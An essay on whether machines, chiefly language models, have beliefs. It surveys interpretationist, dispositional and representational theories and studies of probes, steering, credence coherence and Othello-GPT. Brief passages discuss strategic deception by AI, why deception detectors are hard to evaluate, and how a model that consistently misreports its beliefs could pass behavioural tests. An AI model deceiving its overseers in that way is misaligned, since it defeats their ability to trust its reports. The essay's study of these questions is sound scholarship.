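# Belief, Hypothesis Testing and Imagination in Machines

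## What a belief is, and how the machines in question work

Belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. People believe a great many ordinary things, such as that they have heads or that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and rarely think about any of them. Philosophers have asked since antiquity how belief relates to knowledge and what makes a belief reasonable. In the twentieth century they extended the discussion to machines, from thermostats to chess computers, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have since made it much more practical. These programs make fluent statements about the world, withdraw them when a user objects, propose explanations and ways to test them, and write stories about things that never happened. Whether any of this counts as believing something, testing a belief, or imagining a situation without taking it to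 be real depends partly on what those words mean and partly on what happens inside the machine.

### One proposition and several attitudes

The sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" expresses a proposition, which is something true or false that belongs to no particular language. "Madrid es la capital de España" expresses the same one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who believed, as modern English speakers do, that the earth moves, though he would have said so in Italian. An attitude is the stance someone takes towards a proposition, and people can take different attitudes towards the same one. One person may believe that Madrid is the capital, another may doubt it, and a third may hope that it is.

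Believing something is different from saying it. An actor can say a line on stage without believing it, and people hold many beliefs they never mention. Speech is good evidence of belief when the speaker is sincere and understands the words, but both are hard to check in a machine whose only output is text.

Belief also differs from desire in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. If the Spanish government moved to Seville tomorrow, anyone who still believed that Madrid was the capital would be mistaken. A courtier in 1560 who wanted the royal court in Madrid was not mistaken, although the court was elsewhere; the desire was just unsatisfied until Philip II moved there the following year. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes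 down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but if a list doesn't match the basket, the shopper has to change the basket, whereas the detective has to change the list. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, retell the anecdote but oppose using direction of fit to define the two attitudes. It remains the usual starting point for describing how they differ.

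Supposing and imagining differ from believing because neither commits a person to the truth of the proposition. Someone can suppose for the sake of argument that Seville is the capital of Spain, or imagine in some detail the country being governed from there, and still take the train to Madrid to visit the parliament.

A belief is occurrent while it is active in someone's thinking and dispositional when it is not active but the person would bring it to mind if needed. Most beliefs are dispositional at any given moment. Belief also seems to come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0, for certainty that a proposition is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that credences are usually measured through bets. Suppose a ticket is worth a dollar if a restaurant is open and nothing if it is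 closed. Someone with a credence of 0.75 that the restaurant is open should pay at most 75 cents for the ticket. How credence relates to plain belief is unsettled. For example, someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open.

### Belief in a functional sense

None of this yet explains what makes a state a belief. A common answer points to its functional role: what typically causes the state, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four causal relations that philosophers have often treated as characteristic:

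- Inference typically produces beliefs. Someone who believes that the Spanish parliament sits in Madrid, and that a country's parliament sits in its capital, will on reflection come to believe that Madrid is the capital.
- So does perception. Looking at a red shirt in good light causes the belief that the shirt is red.
- Beliefs combine with desires to produce intentions. A person who wants to see the Spanish capital, and believes that it is Madrid, will plan a trip to Madrid unless some stronger desire interferes.
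- In conditions that favour sincerity, a belief leads to an assertion of what the person believes.

The word "typically" matters in all four, because a frightened dissident who keeps quiet and a tired reasoner who misses an inference both still hold their beliefs.

A definition by role doesn't specify what a thing is made of. A hard drive, for example, can be plastic or steel and can work with magnetic tape or lasers, because it is defined by what it does for the computer. Similarly, none of the four relations mentions neurons, so we can ask whether a machine has a state that plays the role of belief, which is called a functional belief. Theories of belief differ on whether to establish that a system has one from its pattern of behaviour or from a state inside it.

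Whether a machine has beliefs is a separate question from whether it is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be that machine. Even people may have beliefs that are never conscious. Speakers of a language follow its grammar but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, cannot call most of the rules to mind. If knowing a grammar consists in having beliefs about it, which is controversial, then those beliefs guide behaviour without ever being conscious. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that a state that could not become conscious is not mental at all. They would refuse to call a functional belief a belief, but they could still agree with others about whether a given machine has one.

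### How a language model works

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Given "The capital of Spain is", it assigns a high probability to "Madrid" and a very low one to "banana". In symbols, it computes P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each candidate given all the tokens before it.

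The model is a neural network, a stack of layers that do arithmetic on lists of numbers. It first converts each token into such a list. At each layer, a mechanism called attention then updates each token's list with information from the tokens before it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention can add to the list for "it" the information that the word refers to the class. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

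The network uses two sets of numbers, called weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. The network computes the activations while it processes a particular input. The weights loosely correspond to dispositional belief and the activations to occurrent belief, since whatever the model has retained about Spain must be in the weights and whatever it is using at the moment must appear in the activations. The parallel is loose because no programmer wrote an entry for Madrid into the weights.

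The weights come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over text from books, websites and other sources, often trillions of words, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model acquires its own strategies for solving problems, and these are inscrutable to its developers. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth. It rewards plausible continuations, which for a conspiracy theorist's blog means more conspiracy theory.

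Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text and bad at answering questions. Given "What is the capital of Spain?", it may well continue with more quiz questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of requests with good replies, then adjust it towards answers that people or other models rate as helpful, honest and harmless. This rewards factual accuracy directly, at least as far as the raters can judge it. Post-training also gives the model a default persona, the character it speaks as, though a user can easily get it to speak as another.

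To write a reply, the system picks a token according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. The context window is the largest stretch of text the model can process at once, and it has to hold the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user supplies. Because the weights stay fixed during use, two conversations with the same model differ only in the text in the window and in the random choice of tokens. An instance is a model together with the text of one conversation.

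Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can carry intermediate results forward and solve problems that it could not solve in a single pass through the network. Millière and Buckner cite experiments that count against reading this text as a transcript of how the model reached its answer. The logical validity of the written steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is right, and some models performed better after training on steps that made no sense.

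### Probes and steering

If neither the answer nor the written reasoning is a safe guide, researchers can examine the activations. One tool for this is the probe, a simple classifier that they train to read a piece of information off a model's activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, gave models statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", some true and some false, and recorded the activations at the full stop. In the model they examined most closely, a version of Meta's Llama with 32 layers, that means 4,096 numbers per layer. Their probe multiplies each number h (after subtracting its average) by a coefficient w, adds up the products, and squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

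p(true) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training finds the coefficients that best separate the true statements from the false ones, and researchers then test the probe on statements that were not in the training data. Probes from the fourth layer on separated the simple city statements almost perfectly. But when Poulis and colleagues applied the probes from layers 4 to 10 to sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", their classifications were reversed, with true statements classed as false. Only probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence. The early ones had evidently detected something that goes along with truth in sentences without a "not".

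Even a probe that passes such tests shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model does, researchers can steer it, which means changing its activations along a chosen direction and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. For example, when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that when researchers replaced the pattern of activity they had identified with Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had been relying on an intermediate step about Texas that appeared nowhere in the prompt. The same method works on truth. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) took the difference between a model's activations when it was about to give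 a true completion and when it was about to give a false one, and found that pushing the activations along that direction reliably flipped the output.

### Other machines

Other machines besides language models are candidates for having beliefs, and some of the arguments are easier to follow with a simpler example. A thermostat switches the heating on when its sensor registers a temperature below a set point. A rule-based program applies its programmers' rules to facts they entered, so when asked for Spain's capital, it looks up a stored line containing "Madrid". A game-playing agent with a world model uses it to simulate how each move would change the position, and compares the results before making a move.

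### Why it matters

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the capital of Spain is Barcelona. It may have picked up an error in training, or the user may have asked for a story set in an alternative Spain. The answer may reflect a document in the context window reporting that the government had moved. Or the model may have a state that plays the role of believing that Madrid is the capital, and produce the false sentence anyway. The model could be lying only in this last case, if a lie is a statement that the model believes to be false.

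Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss that definition but focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve something. A stick insect misleads birds without trying to cause a false belief. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then runs off to play, is a harder case. It may expect its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. One way to find out is to see what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Developers would like a detector that catches strategic deception in AI systems during safety tests and in use. To know whether a detector works, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples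 are lacking, because the labels require claims about the model's beliefs and goals.

Desires also depend on beliefs. According to the entry on desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory ties desires to dispositions to act. What a desire leads someone to do depends on what they believe will satisfy it, so a machine with nothing that plays the role of belief could hardly have desires in this sense. Goldstein and Levinstein draw two consequences. On one important account of harm, to be harmed is to have one's desires frustrated, so whether anyone can harm a language model depends partly on whether it has desires, even if harm also requires consciousness. And much of the worry that powerful AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human ones assumes that they will have goals and a view of the world they can use to achieve them.

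## Judging belief by behaviour

People usually find out what others believe by watching and listening. If a woman buys a train ticket to Madrid, asks the way to the parliament when she arrives, and corrects a friend who says that the capital is Barcelona, an observer can conclude that she believes Madrid is the capital without looking inside her head. Most philosophers would call her behaviour evidence of a belief. Some go further and hold that having the belief just is fitting such a pattern of behaviour, whatever inner machinery produces it. The two main theories of this kind are interpretationism and dispositionalism. Both apply directly to machines, whose behaviour is much easier to observe than to explain.

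### Interpretationism

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its maker intended, so an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone playing against a chess computer cannot trace its circuits or run its program by hand, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the full sense of the word.

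According to interpretationism, a system believes a proposition if and only if its behaviour is predictable enough on the hypothesis that it is rational and has a certain set of beliefs and desires, including that belief. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the system's desires as the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs as whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals.

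A single action never settles both what a person believes and what she wants. The woman on the train may want to see the parliament and believe that it is in Madrid, or she may want to avoid it and believe that it is in Seville. If she asks for directions to the parliament, the second reading becomes much harder to defend. The interpreter has to assume that she is rational, because if he could freely suppose that she acts against her own aims, he could reconcile any journey with any beliefs.

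Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, began with someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what the sentences mean, and vice versa. Davidson proposed that the interpreter start by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, an assumption known as the principle of charity. His requirements for belief were stricter than Dennett's, since he held that only a creature that has a language and grasps that beliefs can be false has any beliefs at all. This excludes a dog waiting at the door for its owner, which Dennett would count as having beliefs.

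### Dispositionalism

A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances, as glass tends to break when something hits it. Eric Schwitzgebel has defended a dispositional account of belief since 2002. On this account, someone believes a proposition if and only if they have, robustly and across a wide range of situations, the dispositions characteristic of a person who believes it. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* gives the example of someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Such a person will tend to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste if the friend buys a pair. Each tendency holds only other things being equal. The believer may keep quiet, for example, if the friend is sensitive. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert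 consists in having certain tendencies, although the extravert's brain explains the extraverted behaviour.

On both theories, inner structure matters only because it supports the pattern, but the theories differ on what belongs to the pattern. Schwitzgebel imagines a being made of solid balsa wood that always acts, outwardly, just like someone who believes plaid dungarees are hideous. On Dennett's and Davidson's views, the wooden being would have that belief. Schwitzgebel also counts dispositions to draw conclusions and to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise or silently agreeing. On his view, a being with no experiences would be at best an in-between case.

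Interpretationists and dispositionalists also differ over rationality. Suppose a man sincerely says that Madrid is safe at night but always hurries home when it gets dark. An interpretationist has to look for the set of beliefs and desires that makes best sense of everything he does. A dispositionalist can say that he has some of the dispositions of someone who thinks the city is safe and lacks others, and that there may be no further fact about what he believes.

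For machines, Schwitzgebel proposes a substitute called belief*, which leaves consciousness out. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it to answer related questions, rarely denies it or says it doesn't know, draws the obvious conclusions, and doesn't waver without new evidence. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron and gave it the atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally answered cobalt. Schwitzgebel concluded that such models probably had no belief* about the elements' relative positions, though they did well enough on common knowledge like the capital of France. That model is now well out of date, but the standard still applies to its successors.

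### The thermostat

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that even a thermostat could be said to have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Beliefs are easiest to ascribe to machines whose structure is known, such as thermostats, but ascribing them is most useful for things whose structure is largely unknown.

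McCarthy argued that even a programmer with the full text of a program may have reasons to talk about its beliefs. The programmer usually cannot observe the program's current state directly, and a simulation of the program interacting with its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly. The programmer can also often diagnose a fault as a false belief before looking for the lines of code responsible.

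John Searle asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. By Searle's account, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), McCarthy said it had three beliefs, that it's too hot in here, that it's too cold in here, and that it's just right. Searle, best known for the Chinese room argument against machine understanding, thought this made belief trivial. He wrote in 1980 that any study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not, so a theory that credits a thermostat with beliefs refutes itself. Crediting a thermostat with beliefs would also seem to require crediting a toilet cistern with the belief that it is full.

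Dennett answered that the intentional stance is useful only where it yields predictions that we could not practically get in another way. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone could predict that already. The stance also adds very little for a simple thermostat, since "it switches the heating on below 19 degrees" covers everything the device does.

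Nothing about the thermostat ties its states to temperature in particular. The same switch, attached to a float, would regulate the water level in a tank. Dennett imagined enriching the device step by step. It might detect open windows, check whether anyone is at home and order fuel when supplies run low. With each addition, its inner states would fit fewer other situations, and describing its beliefs would save more effort over listing its rules. Dennett saw no point at which real belief suddenly begins, and he was content to call the plain thermostat a limiting case of belief.

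The reply answers part of Searle's complaint. It explains why calling a chess computer a believer is useful and calling a thermostat one is not, but it makes the difference one of degree, and Searle thought it was one of kind. The example is easier for dispositionalism, because a thermostat has perhaps one of the many dispositions of a person who believes that the room is cold. The person would also tend to put on a jumper, complain, or infer that someone has left a window open.

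### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block raised the opposite problem in 1981 by imagining a machine that converses as sensibly as a person. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that two people could have by typing for an hour. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that sentence and sends back the next line. When the user replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine could discuss Spanish politics for an hour as well as its programmers could. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking when they wrote the list. If he is right, behaving intelligently is not enough for having a mind, because it also matters how the system produces the behaviour.

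Defenders of the behavioural theories have mostly replied that Block's machine is impossible. If only ten words would make sense at each point in a conversation, a conversation of 100 words could go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett concluded that the example has little bearing on how we should judge any machine we could actually meet. But Block was making a point about what intelligence is, and for that the machine only has to be possible in principle. The two positions are compatible, because in a universe too small for the list, rich behaviour can be excellent evidence of belief without being what belief consists in.

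The machine has a weaker claim to belief on Schwitzgebel's account than on Dennett's. If it is not conscious, it lacks the experiences associated with belief. Its other dispositions are also less robust than they seem, because its list runs out after an hour and it can no longer respond. A longer list would only delay this. Within the hour, though, the machine would satisfy most of the conditions for belief*.

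Language models are not machines of this kind, because a network with a trillion weights has no room for 10¹⁰⁰ conversations. It must produce most of its replies in some other way. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that researchers trained to do modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a third. At first the network memorised the training examples, scoring 100% on them and poorly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general procedure that worked well on new sums, and it had lost the memorised answers. For a single fact such as the capital of Spain, a language model may well do something close to looking up an answer, as people do.

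### One number behind sixteen answers

A more practical worry about actual language models is that slightly rewording a question can change the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. If a model's answers to different questions about the same matter are inconsistent, no set of beliefs will predict them. In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* measured how consistent models' answers are.

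They chose three domains in which a model has to judge an uncertain yes-or-no matter:

- whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease, given details such as age, weight and blood pressure history;
- whether a particular player in a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to expose the werewolves among them, is a werewolf;
- whether the average response in a social science experiment was higher under condition A than under condition B.

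Each domain had 500 cases, and nine models answered 16 prompts about every case. Three of the prompts asked for a likelihood, given as a number, on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice among ranges of probability. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which all 16 answers were readable, which was nearly all of them for most models.

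They then supposed that a single hidden number z between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16 answers to a case, and read it as the model's credence. A number can encode anything if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough, so they allowed only very simple rules. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability that the model says yes is given by

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) and β is greater than 0

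The logit maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, with 0.5 at zero. Because β is positive, a higher credence always makes a yes more likely. The model's decision threshold is the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely, which occurs when logit(z) = −α/β. If β = 2 and α = 1.39, the threshold is one third. A model with a credence of 0.2 would then answer yes 20% of the time, and one with a credence of 0.5 would answer yes 80% of the time. With β = 10 and the same threshold, the figures would be about 0.1% and 99.9%, so the model would practically be following a rule of answering yes above the threshold and no below it. The numerical answers fix the scale of z, since the model's stated probability has to equal z on average.

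Twelve of the 13 decisions formed four sets of three, each with its own value of a number r. For r = 2, the instruction in one prompt was to say yes if the probability of disease, p, was at least 1/(r + 1), or one third. Another prompt was a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. The bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, so it is worth taking when p is above one third. In the remaining prompt, missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. The expected harm is then 2p without screening and 1 − p with it, and these are equal when p is one third. Setting r to 4, 9 and 19 gave thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%. For a given r, an agent that only maximises its expected points should switch from no to yes at the same credence in all three framings.

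Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on some of the cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they estimated z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the prediction orders correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. Highly capable models had concordance between 0.8 and 0.95. Weak models scored far lower, as their decisions tended to follow the hidden number only loosely. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, did not improve the predictions.

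A harder test was to predict kinds of decisions not used in the fitting, such as bets after fitting only on thresholds and costs, or decisions in a domain that had been left out. These predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became considerably less accurate for weaker ones. Weaker models were also affected by framing. They often needed a higher credence to say yes when the prompt described the decision as a bet, though Smolin and Wilder note that a cautious person might do the same. These effects had largely disappeared in the strongest model they plotted, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

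Asking a model directly for a probability also worked well. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the hidden number estimated from all the other answers. In a further experiment, the hidden number itself shifted with the reasoning a model wrote before answering, which makes it harder to say whose credence it is.

### When stated confidence and action disagree

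Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found models acting against the confidence they report. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, they asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were, then showed them a prediction market's odds and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that gives an event a 60% chance when the market gives it 75% should bet against it. Each model bet on the side its own estimate favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. Most of the models had bet correctly on a coin toss, so they could evidently do the calculation. The models might reasonably have moved their estimates towards the market's after seeing its odds, but that would justify only smaller bets on the same side.

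In the other two situations, the models could use a search tool if they were unsure of an answer, or faced a user who told them that their answer was wrong. Models with low confidence should search more often and change their answers more readily. They generally did, but the relationship was moderate at best, and close to zero for some combinations of model and confidence measure. Pal and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model for it, by reading the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", and by checking how often it repeated an answer over several attempts. Repetition matched the models' behaviour best, so some of the mismatch between confidence and behaviour may come from poor measurement of confidence.

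Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for a subtler mismatch. They asked models for the probability that a patient had some condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or decline to decide. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than those it clears. Its decisions must then reflect information about the patients that the stated 30% leaves out. The study found such information in all 16 combinations of four models and four diagnostic tasks, though the amount was small for most of the models. Taking the decision into account alongside the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5 or 6% on average for two versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for the smaller Llama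 4 Scout. In nearly every combination, the decisions also shifted towards diagnosis as the stated probability rose.

Model strength does not explain all of these differences in coherence. Smolin and Wilder's results fit a pattern in which older and weaker models are incoherent and newer ones are coherent, and the results of Yamin and colleagues broadly fit it too. In the experiments by Pal and colleagues, a model's consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with its task performance, but when users challenged their answers, the strong Gemini models were no more consistent than much smaller open ones.

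Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a clearer exception in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They let models answer or skip hard exam questions, with one point for a right answer and a stated penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 10/11, or 91%, sure. The models almost never skipped a question, however large the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67% under penalties of 10 or more, but it made the choice with the higher expected score, given its reported confidence, only 26% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, which is newer than several of the models Smolin and Wilder tested, did so 40% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

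Part of the explanation may be what the models had to judge. Smolin and Wilder asked models about patients, players and experiments, whereas Wang and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were correct. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that newer and larger models are generally no better at predicting which tasks they will succeed at, although Claude models improve.

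The scoring also differed. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis estimates each threshold from the model's behaviour, so a model that answers yes too readily can still count as coherent. Wang and colleagues set the threshold by the stated penalty, so a model that ignores the penalty fails. An interpretationist can attribute this failure to the model's desires, because post-training rewards helpful answers, and a system that wanted to answer more than it wanted points would behave this way whatever it believed. So model strength seems to explain much of the difference for judgements about the outside world, but much less when the choice is whether to answer.

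### What successful prediction establishes

Smolin and Wilder's results rule out the sceptical possibility that a model's stated probability is just text with no connection to anything else the model does, at least for capable models in these three domains. By interpretationist standards, this goes a long way towards showing that the models have credences, although the condition requires only that prediction work "well enough" and nobody has said how much concordance that takes. For Schwitzgebel, the results would show that the models have some of the relevant dispositions in one kind of situation, a single decision about a yes-or-no matter.

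A much simpler program could do equally well on part of the test. It could use a formula to turn a patient's age, weight and medical history into a probability of kidney disease, and a few lines of code to answer each of the 16 prompts correctly from that probability. That one number would predict all its answers almost perfectly, yet few people would say that the program, which is like a thermostat with more settings, believed anything about the patient. The language models have a broader range of abilities. The same weights also handle Werewolf and survey experiments, and rules fitted in two domains predict decisions in the third. Dennett's thermostat similarly became a better candidate for belief as it was enriched.

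Prediction also cannot expose a consistent pretence. If a developer trained a model to understate the risk of kidney disease in every answer and decision, the hidden number would settle at the understated risk, and an observer who took it for the model's credence would predict the model's behaviour very well. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. An interpretationist may reply that it makes no sense to say the model believes the risk is higher if it would never act on that belief. If a belief is instead a state inside the system, there could still be a fact about which risk the model represents, and researchers would have to look for it in the activations.

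## Belief as an inner representation

Representationalism is the view that a belief is an internal state with a particular content, which the system uses in the way beliefs are used.

### The belief box

Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who did most to develop this view, held that people think in sentence-like symbols, and that to believe something is to use such a symbol in a certain way. Philosophers often describe this with an imaginary belief box. Someone believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain if a symbol with that meaning is in the box. Being "in" the box only means that the person draws conclusions from the symbol and relies on it to decide how to get what they want, so the box isn't a particular place in the brain. If the same symbol were in a desire box, they would want Madrid to be the capital.

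On this view, Block's conversation machine would have no beliefs, because it has no single state that it uses whenever the Spanish capital matters. It stores whole conversations, each with its own copy of the word "Madrid". A rule-based program that looks up the capital does have such a state, the stored line containing "Madrid". Some programs also keep entries that their programmers call beliefs.

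In the 1990s Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed belief-desire-intention agents, which keep separate records of the state of the world, their goals and the plans they have committed to. One of their systems, tested at Sydney airport, scheduled incoming aircraft. The agent for a flight might store the wind speed and the aircraft's position as beliefs, and landing at a certain time as a goal. In each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs with new data and looks for plans whose starting conditions match them. It then commits to a plan, carries out the next step, and drops any goal it has reached or can no longer reach.

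Calling part of a program a "belief" does not show that it is one. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then treated the names as evidence that the programs understood. He suggested trying a name like G0034 instead. If someone renamed the agent's beliefs this way, the agent would still schedule the same landings. The wind entry resembles a belief because it changes when the wind does and combines with goals to determine what the agent does. A list of capitals that a program only prints on request barely plays this role. The line containing "Madrid" would be more like a belief if the program also used it to plan journeys and replaced it after reliable news that the government had moved.

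Rao and Georgeff kept the stored beliefs in their working systems simple, without "or" or "if". An agent could record that the wind was northerly, but not that either the wind would change or the runway would close. A representationalist could say that the agent has a few beliefs about a narrow subject, or that it has none because belief requires richer reasoning.

The wind entry is clearly about wind speed, because a programmer reserved it for that and connected it to instruments. Nobody did this for a language model's activations, so something else must determine what they represent.

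### How Othello-GPT represents a board

Philosophers have proposed several conditions that an inner state must meet to represent something. Goldstein and Levinstein survey these conditions, and their main example is a small language model that learned the board game Othello. In Othello, two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game.

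*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games of Othello. Each game was a list of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3", and the model had to predict the next one. It received no rules and no board, and nothing in its input showed that C4 is next to B4. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. A version trained without any games that opened with C5 still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so the model had not simply memorised games.

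One condition is that the state carries information about what it represents, as a thermometer reading does about temperature. Fred Dretske required the state to make what it represents certain, given normal background conditions. Others require only that the state make it more likely. Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Their best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, which falls short of Dretske's standard but easily meets the weaker one. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% of squares when applied to an untrained network.

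This condition is easy to satisfy, because any full record of the moves determines the whole board position. The successful probe was itself a small neural network and might have worked out the colour changes from such a record. A linear probe is much less able to do this, because it only multiplies and adds. Li and colleagues' linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced these errors to the labels. Linear probes work very well if they classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. These labels suit the model's task, since the rule for a legal move is the same for both players.

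In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how much of the probes' success the moves alone could explain. Simple classifiers received a summary of who had placed a disc on which square, with no information about colour changes. With the labels black, white and empty, the classifiers got 80% of squares right and the linear probe got 74%. With the labels mine, theirs and empty, the classifiers got 81% and the linear probe got 99%. The model's activations therefore contain the results of the colour changes in a form that a linear probe can read.

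A representation must also help to cause the system's behaviour. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then checked whether the model's predictions were legal on the altered board. They counted as errors any illegal moves among the top predictions and any legal moves missing from them. If the change had not affected the predictions, there would have been an average of 2.68 errors per position, but there were only 0.12. In positions that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The researchers had to repeat the change in each later layer, because otherwise the next layer tended to restore the original colour, apparently from information they had left untouched.

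Fodor also required that representations cause behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Othello-GPT meets this requirement less well. Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that it derives legal moves from the board position partly through thousands of narrow rules, whereas a person would apply the one rule about trapping discs.

Structural theories require the relations among inner states to mirror those among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. When Li and colleagues plotted the probe's coefficients for each square, neighbouring squares tended to lie near each other, forming a distorted grid. The evidence is weak, since probes on an untrained network produced a jumbled version of the same grid. Structure alone also couldn't settle what the states represent. Rotating an Othello board 180 degrees preserves the relations between squares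 and the set of legal games, so a perfect inner grid would match both orientations equally well. A state is tied to square A1 in particular because it responds to moves around A1 and affects predictions about them.

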